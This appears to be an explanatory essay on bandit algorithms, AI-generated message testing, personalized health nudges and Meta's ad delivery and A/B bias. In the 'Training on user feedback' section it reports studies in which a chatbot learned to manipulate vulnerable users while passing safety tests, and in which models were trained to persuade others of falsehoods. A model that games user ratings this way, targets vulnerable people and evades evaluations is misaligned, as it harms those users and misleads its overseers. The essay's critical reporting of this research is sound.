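Thompson sampling loses fewer responses to weak variants than a fixed test does. In Feit and Berman's website example, it produces 136 more clicks, out of almost 70,000, than a single test of the most profitable size. This gain is tiny, but the example has only two versions, and the advantage grows with the number of variants. Because language models can write many variants, they make bandit methods such as Thompson sampling more valuable.

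### A field test with 50 emails

*Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (Lee, Samson and colleagues, 2026) reports how this worked at Meta. In the main experiment, the researchers sent each of 5.1 million people one of 50 versions of a promotional email. Human writers had produced ten versions. A language model had written the other 40 with the help of a ranking model trained on the advertiser's earlier A/B tests, and people had reviewed the candidates. The researchers split the recipients into three batches. They divided the first batch equally among the versions and used Thompson sampling to assign versions in the other two.

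The best AI email had a 45.1 percent higher open rate than the best human one. In two smaller experiments, with a push notification and another email, the best AI version led by 46.7 and 36.2 percent, respectively. The groups were large, so luck explains little of these differences.

However, the AI also had four times as many attempts. It wrote 80 percent of the emails in the main experiment and 80 percent of the top ten. The best six were all AI emails, but that would happen about one time in four even if authorship made no difference. Only 22 of the 50 emails beat the human average. The typical AI email was therefore probably no better than the typical human one, and the advantage came from a few outstanding versions. A few outstanding versions are still enough for a sender who can test 50 emails and keep only the best one.

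The ranking model was much less useful for picking the winner. It ranked the winning email 19th, and the email it ranked first finished 43rd. Its top 30 included five of the six emails that beat the best human-written one, while a random 30 would have included between three and four on average. This comparison slightly understates the model's usefulness, because the model had already removed weaker drafts. The results suggest that such predictions are more useful for building a list of candidates than for choosing among them.

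Lee and colleagues then used the open rates they had observed to simulate the test with and without Thompson sampling. With 40 versions and 100,000 emails, testing on equal groups lost an average of 0.44 opens for every open that a typical human email would get, compared with always sending the best version. Thompson sampling cut this loss to 0.16, though both methods almost always ended up with an email that beat the best human one. When the researchers included only the ten AI emails that the ranking model ranked highest, neither method ever found such an email, because none of the ten beat the best human one.

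### What bandits cannot do

A bandit can make a test more efficient, but it can only choose among the messages it is given. It also needs quick responses. Clicks arrive within hours, but a donation may take days and a vote takes months, so senders are tempted to settle for clicks. The charity would have chosen the otter email if it had done that.

A bandit algorithm also yields little data on the variants it abandons, because it stops showing them. Like an A/B test, it needs a control group to measure a persuasive effect. A basic bandit treats all viewers alike, whereas a contextual bandit also uses facts about each viewer. On ad platforms, the delivery algorithm can bias both A/B tests and bandits, and it may have biased AdLlama's training data in this way.

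Feit and Berman mention another advantage of an ordinary test, its transparent decision point. They mean this as a convenience for managers, but it also matters for manipulation, because somebody usually looks at the winning message before it goes out to everyone else. A bandit has no such point, so an invented claim, such as the donor who doubles every gift, could get most of the traffic before anyone has looked at it.

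### How much political ads differ

The winner's gain depends heavily on t, and nobody outside the companies that run the tests knows t for most kinds of messages. Political ads are an exception. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analyzes 146 experiments that 51 American campaigns ran in 2018 and 2020 through Swayable, a company that tests ads in online surveys. The experiments tested 617 ads on more than 500,000 respondents.

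In each experiment, Swayable showed people either one of the campaign's videos or an unrelated public service announcement, for example about texting while driving, and then asked how likely they were to vote for the candidate. The researchers had access to every experiment that met their criteria, whatever its result, which makes the archive much more trustworthy than a collection of published success stories. However, it contains only ads for Democrats or against Republicans.

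The table gives the effects on vote choice on a 100-point scale. "Downballot" means races below the presidency, such as those for Congress. The text of the published article gave the spread for 2018 as 1.5 points, which *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* corrects to 1.4.

| Elections | Average effect of an ad | Standard deviation of true effects |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
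| 2020, downballot | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 2020, presidential | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The standard deviation of the ads' effects is about half the average effect, so ads are commonly 50 percent better or worse than average. These figures estimate the true differences between ads, after removing noise. They are uncertain, especially for the 2020 downballot races, where the data are barely compatible with all ads being equally good.

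The absolute differences between ads are small, so small tests will often miss them. The archive has about four ads per experiment and roughly 650 respondents per group. If individual answers vary by 25 points, picking the best of four ads would gain about 1.2 points in a typical 2018 race, half as much again as the average ad achieved. In the 2020 presidential race it would gain only about 0.1 points. Testing helps most where voters haven't made up their minds, and a presidential election with two famous candidates leaves little room for any ad to stand out.

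### Why theories don't replace tests

Campaigns could skip testing if experts knew what makes an ad persuasive. Hewitt and colleagues collected theories from research and campaign professionals, and had students rate the ads on the relevant features. These included whether an ad was positive or negative, whether it tried to make viewers angry, who delivered the message, and whether it gave facts about policy.

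Almost none of the features predicted success consistently. There were 39 opportunities for a feature to show a statistically significant effect in the same direction in every kind of election for which it had ratings, and this happened only once. Pushier ads made people like the candidate more, but did not consistently change how they planned to vote. Even this result is shaky, because the raters barely agreed on which ads were pushy (0.22 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, according to the errata).

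Together, the main features explained between 0 and 39 percent of the variation in effects on vote choice, depending on the election. (The article gave the upper figure as 32 percent.) The features that worked in 2018 mostly failed in 2020, so explaining even 39 percent of the variation in one election would be of limited use in the next. The researchers conclude that what persuades voters changes with the context.

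Another possible explanation is that the students rated the wrong features, or rated the right ones too crudely, and a language model might find patterns they missed. But a reward model trained on one election's winning messages would still predict poorly in later elections if those patterns don't last. The finding therefore favors fresh tests over expert advice and old data. It also helps explain why campaigns would want many different variants, since they can't tell in advance which kind will work.

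### Why testing favors rich campaigns

Hewitt and colleagues also simulated what testing is worth to a typical US Senate campaign. They assumed that making an ad costs $15,000, that each survey respondent costs $2.50, and that ordinary advertising wins one vote per $200. Under these assumptions, a campaign should spend 10 to 13 percent of its media budget on making and testing ads.

A campaign with $1 million would win 5,000 votes without testing and 1,581 more with it. A campaign with $5 million would win 25,000 votes without testing and 15,197 more with it. With five times the money, the richer campaign gains almost ten times as many votes from testing. It can afford to test more ads on more people, so it finds a better one, and it can show that ad to more voters. The researchers argue that experiments therefore increase the influence of money in elections.

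The argument is convincing, but the vote totals depend on assumptions that nobody has tested well. People in a survey watch the whole ad and answer right afterward, while television viewers may ignore it and will vote weeks later. The researchers scaled the survey effects down about a hundredfold to match estimates from real campaigns, and assumed that differences between ads shrink in the same proportion. If the ads that do best right after viewing are also the ones people forget soonest, testing would be much less useful. Four of the eight authors have a financial interest in Swayable, although others did the analysis.

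Generative AI lowers the cost of making an ad, which is one of the inputs to the simulation. At $15,000 per ad, a campaign with $110,000 for testing could make four ads and show them to 20,000 respondents. If generated ads cost almost nothing, the same money would pay for testing 20 ads on 44,000 respondents. This should help small campaigns more than large ones, because going from four variants to 20 raises m by 0.84, while going from 20 to 100 raises it by only 0.64. The gap between small and large campaigns would narrow only if the generated ads really differ from each other. It would not close, because respondents still cost money and a better ad is worth more to a campaign that can afford to show it to everyone.

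## Learning what works on one person

The email that gets the best response across the river charity's whole list may still fail with a subscriber who ignores photographs and opens every email with a number in it. To find what works on her, the charity has to learn from her own responses. This is the hardest step in the process, because a language model can write her a thousand emails but she will respond to only a few.

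### Four parts of a response

A person's response to a variant is the sum of four parts:

response = average effect + extra effect on the group + extra effect on this person + noise

Suppose the email with numbers gets clicks from 4 percent of the whole list. It does 1 point better among anglers and another 2 points better with one particular angler, so her true chance of clicking is 7 percent. Nobody can observe that chance, because she either clicks, which counts as 100, or doesn't, which counts as 0. Her personal taste contributes 2 points to the result, while noise contributes +93 if she clicks and −7 if she doesn't.

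The charity can average out noise over thousands of subscribers when it measures the first part, and over all its anglers when it measures the second. For the third part, it can average only over the emails it sends to this one woman.

Ads get even fewer responses. If people each see 20 ads with a click rate of 1 percent, about 82 percent of them never click, 17 percent click once, and fewer than 2 percent click more than once. Even a click reveals little, since the picture, the wording, the time of day or an accidental tap could explain it.

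Suppose she clicks on 2 percent of the ads with numbers and 1 percent of the ads with photographs. By the standard formula for comparing click rates, a sender would need about 2,300 views of each kind to detect the difference. At one ad a day, that would take almost 13 years.

A sender can act on a best guess instead, but that guess would barely use her history. The formula that shrinks a winner's measured lead, t² / (t² + s²), also gives the right weight for her own clicks, where t is how much people differ in their preference for numbers over photographs. If t is half a percentage point, which is a lot when the click rate is 1 percent, then after ten ads of each kind the error s is about 4.4 points and the weight is about 1 percent. The other 99 percent of the estimate comes from other people, so what an advertiser learns about her from clicks is almost entirely about people like her.

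### How a contextual bandit pools people

Using other people's responses to predict one person's is called pooling. A contextual bandit does this automatically, usually with a prediction of this kind for each variant:

predicted response = variant's average + (fact about the recipient × variant's weight for that fact) + the same for every other fact

For each recipient, the software looks up facts about her, such as whether she has a fishing licence, and predicts her response to every variant. It usually sends the variant it predicts will work best, but sometimes tries another to keep learning, for example through Thompson sampling. It then records what she does and adjusts the weights, which changes the predictions for everybody else too.

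Suppose subscribers with a fishing licence click on the email with numbers more often than the one with photographs, while other subscribers do the opposite. The weight for "has a fishing licence" then rises for the numbers email and falls for the photograph email. A new subscriber with a licence will probably get the numbers email first, even though she has never clicked on anything.

This works only if the weights differ between variants. If a fishing licence adds one point to every email's prediction, their ranking stays the same, and anglers get the same email as everyone else.

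The facts can also include a person's own behavior. The charity could record that she ignored the last three photographs, and the bandit would learn from all subscribers what people usually do next. Her reactions then affect what she gets, but the software still assumes they predict her next response as they would anyone else's. A separate model for each person avoids that assumption but starts with no data. A compromise is to start everyone with the group's weights and move toward the person's own as her responses accumulate.

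### When a person's own history is enough

The person's own responses deserve more weight when they are frequent and each one carries more information than a click, so three weeks of daily ratings can reveal more about one person than years of ads. Suppose someone rates one message a day from 1 to 5. If her ratings of similar messages vary by 1 point and people's preferences for numbers over photographs vary by half a point, the formula gives her own history a weight of 56 percent after ten messages of each kind, which takes about three weeks.

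Health apps come close to this situation, because people let them send messages every day and measure the results. *Personalized HeartSteps* (2019) describes a 90-day trial in which an algorithm decided up to five times a day whether to suggest physical activity, while a wristband counted steps. The algorithm could make up to 450 decisions per person.

Even then, it is easy to see personalization where there is none. *Did we personalize?* (Ghosh, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined data from 91 HeartSteps users. For one user, the algorithm predicted after the first few days that a suggestion would always help. For another, it predicted a benefit mainly when the person's recent walking at that time of day had been regular. Both patterns look like personalization but could have arisen by chance, because the algorithm chooses partly at random and its early choices determine which data it gets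 later. Ghosh and colleagues propose running the same algorithm on simulated users for whom the pattern has no basis and counting how often it still appears. A company that claims to know what works on each customer should be able to pass such a test.

Senders can learn faster from what people write. A person who writes "I don't like meditation" tells the sender more than one who ignores 100 ads for meditation classes. Before language models, software could do little with such a sentence unless a programmer had anticipated it. A chatbot can now use it in its next reply. But people don't always know what will change their behavior, so what they write is evidence of what they like rather than of what will persuade them.

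### Do learned choices beat random messages and profiles?

The health trials are the best available evidence on adaptively selecting messages for individuals, although most of their algorithms pooled data from many people. *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning* (Aguilera, Arévalo Avalos et al., 2024) reports a 24-week trial of 168 people with diabetes and symptoms of depression. One group received text messages that a contextual bandit picked each day, using earlier step counts, earlier messages, and facts such as age and depression scores. A second group received random messages from the same collection, and a third received only a weekly question about mood. Daily steps rose by 19 percent with the bandit, 1.6 percent with random messages and 3.9 percent with the weekly question.

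Part of the apparently large benefit from personalization has a simpler explanation. Both daily systems could also send nothing. The bandit left out the motivational message 9 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for random selection, and the feedback on steps 6 percent of the time, compared with almost 20. Its group therefore got about 18 percent more messages. That group also started with the fewest steps, which left it more room to improve.

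A much larger trial compared learning what works on each person with relying on a profile. Lee, Hegde and colleagues (2025), in *A Personalized Exercise Assistant using Reinforcement Learning (PEARL)*, randomly assigned 13,463 Fitbit users to four groups for 60 days. The control group got no messages. The other three got one a day from a shared collection of more than 150. Language models had drafted some of these messages, and experts had checked them. The first of the three groups got random messages. For the second, a fixed rule chose messages based on a survey about each person's obstacles to exercise, so somebody who had trouble planning got more messages about planning.

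For the third group, a contextual bandit chose among six themes and two times of day, based on each person's survey answers, age, recent steps, earlier messages and other facts. Its reward was the change in a person's steps from their usual level over the next 24 hours. Every night, the researchers updated it with data from everyone in the group. It followed its best prediction 70 or 80 percent of the time and otherwise chose at random.

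| Comparison | Extra daily steps, month 1 | Extra daily steps, month 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit vs. no messages | 296 | 210 |
| Bandit vs. random messages | 218 | 147 |
| Bandit vs. survey profile | 238 | 135 |
| Survey profile vs. random messages | −20 | 12 |

In the first month, participants walked 238 more steps a day under the bandit than under the profile (p = 0.002), a difference of about 4 percent of what they walked before the trial. But the researchers had chosen four comparisons in the second month as their main test, including the bandit against the profile and against random messages, and none was statistically significant. In the abstract of the journal version, Lee, Hegde and colleagues (2026) conclude that the adaptive approach "outperformed static behavioral rules", but the evidence for this comes from the first month.

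The analysis included only the 7,711 participants (57 percent) who had enough data and a low enough step count at the start. Excluding the rest could have distorted the comparisons, but the bandit and profile groups each kept 58.6 percent of their members. Most of the researchers worked at Google, which owns Fitbit.

Choosing messages by profile did no better than chance, perhaps because the fixed rule was poor. The rule favored messages about places to exercise, and users complained that these assumed sidewalks or stairs they didn't have. The bandit could drop a theme that failed, while the rule kept sending it for 60 days. So the trial shows that a learned rule can beat one that experts wrote in advance, but not that a person's own reactions are more useful than her profile.

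Some of the gain may not have come from personalization. Compared with random selection, the bandit sent more messages in the evening and more about people's ability to exercise, the theme that received some of the best ratings. An ordinary bandit that treated everyone alike could have learned both. The trial had no group that used one, so it cannot show how much of the gain came from personalization. *NudgeRank* (2024) reports that 84,764 users of a health app who got personalized messages every day for 12 weeks walked 6.17 percent more than users who got none, but that comparison cannot show whether personalization helped at all.

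### Adding a language model

Two field studies combined a bandit with a language model that wrote messages for each person. One compared five systems over 28 days and led to two papers. *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (Song, Hofer and colleagues, 2025) covers the algorithms and ratings, and *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (Hofer, Song and colleagues, 2026) adds interviews. Of the 93 people who enrolled, 54 took part. Most were students or others connected with a university, and their average age was about 22.

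Each day, participants answered questions about their confidence, their openness to social influence, and whether they were focused on gains or on avoiding losses. They also wrote a few words about their day. The app then picked one of the five systems at random, sent a message encouraging physical activity, and asked for a rating from 1 to 5. Every message used one of four techniques: tracking one's own activity, stressing the benefits of exercise, stressing the harms of inactivity, or comparing oneself with others.

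| System | Who chose the technique | Who wrote the message | Information used | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Chance | Psychologists | None | 2.62 |
| Bandit | Bandit | Psychologists | Day's answers, all participants' ratings | 2.76 |
| Model | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Day's answers and free text | 3.79 |
| Model with history | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | The same, plus the person's own earlier messages and ratings | 3.89 |
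| Bandit and model | Bandit | GPT-4 Turbo | Day's answers and free text, all participants' ratings | 3.79 |

Participants gave 941 ratings. The three systems with a language model scored about a point higher than the other two, and the differences among those three were small enough to be chance. Adding the bandit to the model did not measurably help.

The bandit had little chance to show a benefit. On its own, it received only 191 ratings, fewer than 50 per technique. The model stressed the benefits of exercise, the technique participants rated highest, in 60 to 70 percent of its messages. It favored this technique from the start, while the bandit had to find it by trying different ones.

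The bandit's formula, as Song and colleagues give it, also has a flaw. Its adjustment for a participant's state is the same for all four techniques, so it cancels out when the bandit compares them. Unless the app's software differed from the published formula, the bandit would choose in the same way for a confident person and a discouraged one. It could therefore only find the technique that worked best across all participants, and its failure is weak evidence about bandits that match techniques to people.

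The system with a history is a better test of learning from one person, because it was the only one that used the participant's own earlier reactions. After adjustment, participants rated its messages 0.08 points higher than those of the model that read only the day's answers (95 percent confidence interval −0.16 to 0.31). That rules out a large benefit in this setting but not a modest one. Each participant rated fewer than four of these messages on average, and the history covered at most ten exchanges. One of the nine people interviewed thought these messages had the most potential and would have done best in a longer study.

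It is also unclear why participants preferred the model's messages. They were longer than the psychologists' templates, and the length alone may have made them seem more personal. In the interviews, people mostly wanted the app to acknowledge what they had written. One complained, "I gave this whole message for like nothing". Their preferences were not very stable either, since the interviewees changed their rankings when Hofer and colleagues explained how the app had produced each message. The ratings also may not predict whether anybody walked more.

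The other study measured behavior but had only 16 participants. In *Exploring Personalized Health Support through Data-Driven, Theory-Guided LLMs*, Wang, Griffith and colleagues (2025) tested HealthGuru, a chatbot for improving sleep. A contextual bandit suggested activities such as walking, yoga or reading based on the time of day, temperature and weather. It learned from the sleep score that a ring recorded afterward, and kept separate weights for each activity so that the weather could change which one it suggested. A language model then adapted the suggestion to the conversation. When one user said he was recovering from COVID, it replaced an outdoor walk with gentle stretching.

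The eight-week study began with 16 days of observation. Participants then used HealthGuru for 20 days and a simpler chatbot for 20, in varying order. With HealthGuru, they slept 22 minutes longer per night, had higher activity scores, and reported following more of the recommendations (48 percent compared with 37 percent). However, the sleep score, which the bandit was supposed to raise, did not improve significantly (78.3 compared with 75.3, p = 0.48). The paper gives identical test statistics for sleep time and activity, so one of those results may be a copying error.

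The simpler chatbot could also read the ring's data, but it lacked the bandit, the local weather data and the instructions based on theories of behavior change. Any of these could explain the gains, though the bandit is unlikely to, because participants used HealthGuru on only about eight of the 20 days, which gave the bandit few results to learn from.

So whether learning from a person's responses helps depends on what it is compared with. In PEARL, a bandit that learned from responses beat a fixed rule based on a survey, at least for a month. But when a language model could read what people had written that day, neither the bandit nor the person's own history produced a clear improvement. For a sender with a chatbot, asking people about themselves may take much less effort than experimenting on them.

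### Training on user feedback

A chatbot can also learn from users' responses through training, which changes the model itself. In a 2024 study by Williams and colleagues, a chatbot trained this way learned to encourage harmful behavior in the vulnerable 2 percent of its users while treating nearly everyone else properly. All the users were simulated by language models, which wrote their background descriptions and rated the chatbot's replies in their role.

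The researchers started with the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, a small model that had already gone through safety training. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, and the researchers then trained it to make well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely. In the therapy-like conversations, users wanted to do something harmful, such as using drugs or stealing. When all the users were vulnerable and rewarded encouragement, the model learned to encourage them within a few rounds. When only some were vulnerable, the model could get the highest possible score only by treating them differently from the others, and it learned to do that too.

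Companies usually pay people to rate a model's answers. The model has no information about who will rate a particular answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that raters have in common. When users give the ratings, the conversation contains clues about the rater, so the model can learn a different approach for each kind of person.

The chatbot recognized a type of person from the description and applied what had worked on others of that type. It still could not learn about the individual user, because each therapy conversation consisted of a single reply and gave it no reactions to learn from. Of the four parts of a response, it had learned the extra effect on a group. Williams and colleagues report that the result also held when the descriptions did not hint at who was gullible, as long as something else distinguished the vulnerable users. A model can therefore target a person for manipulation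 in her first conversation, because it has already been trained on people like her.

Standard tests for flattery and toxic language mostly failed to detect the problem. The model trained with 2 percent vulnerable users scored about the same on them as before, probably because the tests lacked the cues that triggered its behavior. Adding safety examples to the training data barely reduced the harm in these conversations, even when they made up to 75 percent of the data. When the researchers had the model write out its reasoning first, it almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user. Larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful after such training.

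Later experiments have tested related forms of learning. In *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models*, Ju, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three models to persuade others of false facts, for instance that a writer from Munich had worked in Paris. The models tried eleven strategies, such as appealing to authority or giving many arguments, and training favored the ones that succeeded. After training, most of the strategies worked more often. The best strategy depended on the claim and on the listener, but every listener was another language model. In El and Zou's 2025 experiment, competing for an audience's approval made models less truthful. Those models were likewise trained on simulated people, and they were rewarded for appealing to an audience rather than to an individual.

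Participants in the 2026 interviews by Hofer and colleagues had told the exercise app about anxiety, overwork and the death of a relative. Some shared things with it that they would not tell their friends, because they did not expect a machine to judge them. Real users may therefore volunteer the kind of clues about vulnerability that Williams's team had to write into its simulated users.

### Evidence from harmful settings

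None of these experiments tested harmful messages selected based on a real person's own reactions. The health trials involved real people, but the messages were meant to help them, and the clearest gain over using a profile was about 240 steps a day. The experiments on manipulation and deception used simulated targets. The evidence that this kind of selection is dangerous is therefore indirect, and any numerical estimate of its effect on victims is a guess.

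Better evidence will be hard to get. Researchers would have to let a system repeatedly try to harm people and learn from its successes. Williams and colleagues mention the cost and the ethical problems of doing so. Companies and fraudsters may have such data, but they have little reason to publish it.

The known limits on learning also protect some people more than others. A sender can learn almost nothing from somebody who scrolls past a few ads, but somebody who writes to a chatbot or a supposed friend every day for two months gives replies that are frequent and detailed enough to learn from. A manipulator could use those replies to test different approaches on her, but might do almost as well by just having a model read what she writes.

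## How ad platforms deliver messages and measure responses

The river charity decides which subscriber gets which email. If it buys ads on Facebook or Instagram instead, Meta makes much of that decision. The charity supplies the variants and describes the people it wants to reach, and Meta's delivery algorithm then selects which user sees which ad.

### The ad auction

Before an ad runs, the advertiser sets a budget and chooses a goal, such as clicks or purchases. The advertiser can also set a maximum bid or leave the bidding to the platform. Meta's *Bidding overview* explains that the system uses the goal "to decide which people get your ad".

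Whenever the platform has space to show someone an ad, it holds an auction among all the ads that could go to that person. The highest bid doesn't always win. Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, quote Facebook's explanation that the winner is the ad with the highest "total value". The marketing agency Power Digital gives the formula:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality

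The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that the person will do what the advertiser wants. An ad's quality depends partly on users' feedback, so an ad that annoys people needs a higher bid to win the auction.

Suppose the charity bids $30 per donation for an ad about trout. Meta predicts that an angler who sees it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of donating and that a teenager has a 1 in 5,000 chance. The ad is then worth 3 cents in the auction for the angler and 0.6 cents in the one for the teenager. If a shoe shop's ad is worth 1.5 cents in both auctions and the quality scores are equal, Meta shows the trout ad to the angler and the shoe ad to the teenager, even though the charity wanted to reach both.

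Now the charity replaces the trout in its ad with the tonnage of rubbish it removed, and the prediction for the angler drops to 1 in 2,500. The new ad is worth only 1.2 cents, so the angler, too, sees the shoe ad. The charity lost this viewer by changing only the content of its ad.

### How content changes the audience

Ali, Korolova and colleagues measured how an ad's content affects who sees it by running ads with the same target audience and budget but different content. Ads about bodybuilding reached audiences over 80 percent male, and ads about cosmetics reached audiences over 90 percent female. In the most extreme cases, job ads for the lumber industry reached an audience that was 90 percent male, and job ads for supermarket cashiers reached one that was 85 percent female.

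The researchers also made some pictures almost completely transparent, so that people saw a blank white square but software could still read the image. Facebook still delivered these ads differently depending on the picture. Since viewers couldn't see any difference between the ads, the algorithm must have classified the pictures automatically.

Political ads show the same pattern. In *Ad Delivery Algorithms*, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) found that, with identical targeting, registered Democrats made up over 65 percent of the audience for Democratic campaigns' ads and under 40 percent for Republican ones. When the researchers targeted conservatives, 1,000 views cost $15.39 for a Bernie Sanders ad and $10.98 for a Donald Trump ad. When they targeted liberals, the Trump ad cost more. A campaign therefore pays more to reach the other side's likely supporters, the people it most needs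 to persuade.

A sender who uploads several variants of a message can personalize it without having any personal data, because the platform uses its own data to match variants to recipients.

### Why a platform's A/B test is biased

In an A/B test on Meta, the platform randomly makes each user eligible for either ad A or ad B. The delivery algorithm then chooses who in each group sees the ad, favoring the people most likely to respond to it. The result therefore mixes the effect of the ad with the effect of its audience, a problem known as divergent delivery.

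Braun and Schwartz (2024), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, encountered the problem when they tested recruitment ads for the City of Detroit on Facebook in 2018. Women made up 52.2 percent of the people who saw ads for a domestic violence officer and 47.4 percent of those who saw ads with a male patrol officer in the foreground. That gap is small, but gender is one of the few characteristics an advertiser can check, and the algorithm uses many more.

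Divergent delivery can even make the worse ad win a test. In a hypothetical example, Braun and Schwartz divide users into "Poets" and "Quants" and compare an ad based on words with one based on numbers. The effects in the table could be, for example, extra purchases per 1,000 viewers.

| Ad | Effect on Poets | Effect on Quants | Quants among its viewers | Average effect in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
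| Words | 12 | 31 | 42% | 20 |
| Numbers | 8 | 29 | 74% | 24 |

The words ad works better on both Poets and Quants, but the numbers ad wins the test because more of its viewers are Quants, who respond strongly to either ad. If Quants made up 57 percent of both audiences, the words ad would win by 23 to 20. The advertiser can't correct the error, because the platform doesn't report which viewers are Quants.

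Meta's own records show that unequal audiences are common. *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025) compared the viewers of competing ads in 181,890 A/B tests on 86 characteristics. In 22 percent of these comparisons, the averages differed by more than a fifth of a standard deviation. Advertisers caused some of these differences, because many tests deliberately compared different audiences or goals. In tests with the same goal, audience, budget and bidding for each ad, the figure was 14.4 percent when advertisers wanted conversions and 5.1 percent when they mainly wanted many people to see the ad. An algorithm that looks for likely buyers is more likely to show each ad to different kinds of people.

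Meta also offers a Lift test, which has a control group. The algorithm selects this group in the same way as the people who see the ad, but at the last moment shows them the next-best ad instead. The two groups are therefore alike, and in 3,204 such tests only 0.16 percent of the comparisons exceeded the same threshold. A Lift test can measure whether an ad works on the people the algorithm chose for it, but Braun and Schwartz point out that comparing the lifts of two ads still means comparing two different audiences.

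Four of the five researchers in the Burtch study work for Meta at least part-time. The researchers argue that A/B tests should include the algorithm's choices, because advertisers want to know how an ad will perform in practice. They also show that advertisers can greatly reduce the imbalance by aiming for reach, fixing where the ads appear, limiting repeat views, and keeping all other settings identical. Very few advertisers do this, and the researchers found only 20 past tests that met their strictest criteria.

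This argument makes sense for a sender who will keep advertising on the same platform. Such a sender, whether a shop or a fraudster, has no reason to care whether an ad wins because of its wording or because of who saw it. But the winning ad may fail in an email or on a poster, and its success is not evidence that its wording is more persuasive.

### A live test of tailored ads

*How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?* (El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of AI-tailored ads on Meta. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 wrote 780 ads for Guardian articles. GPT-4o then scored the ads, mainly on persuasiveness, and the researchers picked high-scoring ones for one article about a difficult hike in Corsica.

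They wrote for four British audiences: women, men, people aged 18 to 24, and people aged 55 and over. They tried three kinds of tailoring. The first changed the tone or addressed the group directly, as in "Fellow adventurers (55+)". The second added themes that might interest the group, such as resilience. The third emphasized details from the article that suited the group.

For each audience, Meta's A/B tool compared five ads with the same picture: one without text, one with untailored text, and one for each kind of tailoring. Each ad ran for three days with a budget of €20 a day and reached about 640 people on average. The table shows the percentage of people reached who interacted with each ad, for example by liking, sharing or commenting.

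| Audience | Picture only | Untailored text | Tailored tone | Added themes | Selected details |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 26 | 21 | 27 | 26 | 25 |
| Men | 21 | 22 | 20 | 24 | 21 |
| Aged 18–24 | 24 | 20 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Aged 55+ | 13 | 19 | 14 | 20 | 19 |

El Fraihi and colleagues compared each kind of text with the picture alone and found no significant overall gain from tailoring. The one significant difference between groups was that a tailored tone reduced engagement among older adults (p = 0.004). This result is hard to interpret because the analysis combined all four tests, so it also included older people who saw ads written for men or women. In the test aimed at older adults, the ad with a tailored tone did about as well as the picture alone, though 5 points worse than the untailored text.

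The untailored text is arguably a better comparison than the picture. A tailored tone did 6 points better than the untailored text among both women and young adults. Each of these differences is larger than chance would usually produce, but none, including the drop among older adults, would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for the table's 12 comparisons between tailored and untailored text. The differences could also arise because the versions reached different audiences.

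The test was too small to rule out modest benefits. With 640 people per ad, it could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 percentage points or more. Detecting an increase from 21 to 23 percent would take about 6,700 people per ad.

The researchers also surveyed 800 people, 200 from each group, who chose among the four ads with text. The untailored ad was the most popular among men and women (42 percent each) and young adults (37 percent), but the three tailored ads together received more votes. Older adults mostly preferred tailored ads. They expected their peers to like the tailored tone best, although it had done worse than the other texts in their group's live test.

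In a third experiment, the researchers removed all targeting by age and gender and let Meta choose the viewers. They ran 30 copies of each ad for 12 hours. The table shows what percentage of the viewers belonged to the group the researchers had written the text for.

| Intended group | Picture only | Tailored tone | Added themes | Selected details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 37 | 46 | 41 | 41 |
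| Men | 63 | 64 | 62 | 62 |
| Aged 18–24 | 41 | 41 | 46 | 49 |
| Aged 55+ | 14 | 8 | 8 | 15 |

Changing only the wording increased the share of women or young adults in an ad's audience by up to about 8 percentage points. But two of the three kinds of tailoring to people over 55 reduced their share. El Fraihi and colleagues suggest that tailoring can't overcome the platform's prediction that a group isn't interested. Low engagement doesn't fully explain the drop, because the ad with added themes reached a smaller share of older people even though it had the highest engagement rate among them in the live test.

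The study covers one article on one company's platforms and uses models from 2024. A newer model might write better ads, but it would still have only the reader's gender or age group to work with. The tailoring was also sometimes slight. For example, the ads with selected details for men and for women both began "Escape the mental grind". The delivery results are stronger than the engagement results, and they show a problem with any live test of tailoring. A tailored ad may get more responses because its text persuaded readers or merely because it attracted different ones.

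### Clicks, purchases and opinions

An ad delivery algorithm can only optimize for responses the platform can observe. Meta's list of optimization goals includes clicks, other engagement, app installs and purchases, but not changes of opinion. The closest item on the list is whether people are likely to remember the ad.

Ad tests often count clicks because clicks are much more common than purchases. If 1 percent of viewers click and 2 percent of those who click buy something, 100,000 views produce 1,000 clicks and 20 purchases. At those rates, by the standard sample-size formula, a sender needs about 43,000 views per ad to distinguish two ads whose click rates differ by a fifth, and about 2.2 million per ad if it compares purchase rates instead. Meta trained AdLlama on clicks for this reason.

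People who click on an ad do not always buy. To help Meta's algorithm find buyers, many shops send it records of purchases on their own websites. Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers* that without such data, the median cost of gaining a customer would rise 31 percent, from $38.16 to $49.93. Ads optimized for purchases also brought in substantially more long-term customers per dollar than ads optimized for clicks, according to a summary by the Becker Friedman Institute.

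Even a count of purchases doesn't show how many the ad caused. Meta's A/B tests have no control group, and they count only purchases that the system can link to an ad, so they miss any others the ad caused. PPC Land's *Meta's suite of truth framework rewrites how advertisers measure ad impact* reports Meta's finding that simple rules for crediting sales made advertisers undervalue its ads by a median of 31 percent. Meta benefits from that conclusion, but a Lift test could check it for a particular campaign.

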